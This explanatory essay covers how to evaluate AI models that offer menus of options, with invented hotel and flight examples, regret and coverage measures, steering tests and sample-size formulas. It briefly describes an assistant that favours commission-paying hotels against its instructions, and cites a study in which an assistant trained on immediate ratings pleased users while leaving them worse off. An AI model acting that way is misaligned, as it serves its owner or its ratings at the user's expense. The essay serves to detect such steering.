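In one published example, a developer tells the model to reply with a single haiku whatever happens, and a user asks for three to choose from. The approved response is one haiku. The example tests whether the model follows the developer's instruction over the user's, so passing it doesn't show whether the model offers options well.

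### Scoring the menu itself

A tester can score a menu by its regret, measured against every option the assistant could have shown and not just those it did. For users of type θ, with share b(θ), who pick option x:

Menu regret = Σ b(θ) × (value of the best option available − value of x)

This total mixes two failures. Either the menu left out what the user needed, or the user picked something else even though it was listed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant finds 40 hotels in Lisbon and lists three, and that we know what each hotel is worth to each kind of user.

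| What the user needs | Share of users | Best of all 40 | Best on the menu | What they picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A central location | 50% | 90 | 90 | 86 |
| A quiet room | 30% | 80 | 75 | 70 |
| Step-free access | 20% | 85 | 25 | 25 |

The average regret is 17 points, of which 13.5 come from hotels missing from the menu and 3.5 from people picking the wrong hotel on it. Clearer labels could reduce regret by at most 3.5 points, so the developer should first work on which hotels the menu includes.

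Coverage is the share of users for whom the menu contains something nearly as good as their best option, say within 10 points. Here it is 80%, but the other 20% are all the users who can't use stairs. A tester should therefore report coverage and regret for each type of user as well as on average.

The tester should measure time to choose from the moment the menu appears until the user settles on an option, including time spent on follow-up questions, and should also count people who give up. If a new menu cuts the median time from 40 seconds to 15 and regret stays the same, the labels have probably improved, but if regret rises, people may be tapping whatever is at the top.

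No published benchmark appears to score an assistant's menus this way. *Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) is the closest in structure. It has 480 scenarios, each with 11 options and a user with three unstated needs. The researchers know how well every option fits, so they could calculate the regret of any menu. But they don't let the assistant present several options, because it could then leave the choice to the user instead of asking questions. For many real requests, that would be a good thing to do. A tester could reuse the scenarios, let the assistant show three options, and score the result.

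Other benchmarks come at the problem from the side:

- *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory* (2026) scores a model's whole set of recommendations against the correct set, with separate measures for wrong additions and omissions. The model has to list every suitable step, though, so it never has to choose a useful few.
- *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) has language models judge which of two lists would suit a user better, given the user's history. The judge compares the lists without having to pick anything from them.
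- *Ask Before You Optimize* (2026) has an agent ask questions with three listed answers. In one version the simulated user must take the closest answer even if none fits, and in another they can write their own. This is a direct way to test what a "none of these" option is worth, but the researchers score the requirements that the agent recovers and not the options.

Regret is hardest to measure when the best option depends on preferences the assistant doesn't know, which is also when menus are most useful. Tang and colleagues' solver can calculate the exact value of a delivery route, but that method can't measure how much a stranger values a quiet room. In tests with real users, a tester can show some of them the full list after they choose and ask whether they would switch.

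### Testing for steering

To measure steering, the tester changes one thing about the presentation, keeps the facts the same, and compares what people pick. Different people should see each version, since someone who sees both will remember their first answer.

1. Swap the order. Each option should appear in each position equally often.
2. Move the "recommended" label. Some people see it on one ticket, some on another, and some see no label.
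3. Reword the options. If the early flight had the more flattering description, give the flattering one to a different ticket, and have someone check that every fact is still there.
4. Restore what the assistant left out. This requires a record of everything the search returned. If many people pick a restored flight, the omission mattered. If nobody picks it but the other tickets' shares change, the restored flight is acting as a decoy.

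In an invented example of the order test, again using a $90 ticket, 58% of people pick the ticket when it is first and 42% pick it when it is last. The order effect is 16 points, which means the ticket's position changes the choice of at least 16 in every 100 people.

The tester needs enough people to tell such an effect from chance. By the usual convention, a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of people needed for each version is then roughly

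n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.58 and p₂ = 0.42, this gives about 150 people per version, or 300 in total. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 52% versus 48%, takes far more people, about 2,450 per version. Many developers could recruit enough people for the first test but not the second, so a small study that finds "no significant order effect" may have had too few people to detect one.

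Language models react to the order of options very differently from people. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), moving a product changed people's choices by about 4 points, which could have been chance, while some models chose almost entirely by position. *The Default Trap* (2026) reports that reversing a list of accounts cut how often agents picked their usual default by 63 to 98 points, but order made almost no difference when the agents had a stated priority to follow. A swap test with simulated users is therefore a good test of an agent that shops for someone, but a poor guide to how a menu affects a person. The same bias can affect any test where a model judges the options. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that AI shoppers picked the first option in 56.3% of nearly 15,000 trials, and recommends controlling for order when inferring preferences from a model's choices.

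Where the assistant puts its opinion needs testing too. In an experiment, *First Impressions* (2026) found that an AI summary of product reviews swayed people more when they saw it before the reviews than after. The reviews had about the same influence either way. A developer could compare a menu that opens with "I'd take the 7 a.m. flight" with one that ends with it.

Moving the recommendation label raises an ethical problem, because the assistant will sometimes recommend a worse option. A company shouldn't tell paying customers that it recommends a ticket it picked at random. It can run the test with paid participants who aren't really travelling, or limit it to options that are nearly tied. A label that moves 15% of people to a better ticket has helped them, so the tester should measure regret as well as how many people switched.

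Some steering tests don't need users. To find out whether commission affects the menu, a tester can give the assistant the same 40 hotels many times, change only which ones pay commission, and count how often each hotel appears on the menu. If a hotel appears on 70% of menus when it pays and 45% when it doesn't, the assistant is favouring hotels that earn its owner money, whatever its instructions are.

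### Why ratings and acceptance rates mislead

People usually rate an assistant before they know how its advice turned out. *RLHS* (2025) describes a study in which people used an assistant to help them decide whether to buy something, then rated the assistant before and after learning the outcome. An assistant trained on immediate feedback had an average rating of 3.74 before and 2.65 after, and its users ended up slightly worse off on average. Another, trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome, was rated 3.71 after the outcome was known, and its users ended up better off.

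Acceptance is no better as a measure. Suppose 90 of 100 users accept the ticket one assistant recommends, and 18 of them later change it. With a second assistant, 75 of 100 accept and 3 later change. Both assistants leave 72 users with a recommended ticket they keep, but the first scores much higher on acceptance even though it caused six times as many changes. People also accept things half-heartedly. Liu and colleagues' simulated users might say "That could work..." in a hesitant voice while a need was still unmet. In about 70% of conversations, the five models that were given only the words settled on a worse option than they could have found. When the researchers told the models at each turn whether the user was really satisfied, this fell to 27%.

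Being asked questions might itself make people less critical of the assistant's reply. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants answer questions with two options each, and the assistant's reply then either respects or breaks one of their firm requirements. A tester could copy this design to check whether people who answered questions are more or less likely to notice a broken requirement.

A trial with real users should randomly assign people to an assistant that acts on a stated assumption, one that asks, or one that shows a menu, and follow them after they book. For flights, it should record changes, refunds, missed trips and complaints, include people who gave up without booking, and ask travelers after the trip whether they would choose the same ticket again. These outcomes are rarer than clicks, so the trial has to be larger than one that measures clicks. Detecting a fall in changed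 bookings from 10% to 6% takes about 720 people per group. To learn whether the assistant works as well for older users, or for speakers of a different dialect, the developer needs about that many people from each of those populations in every trial group.
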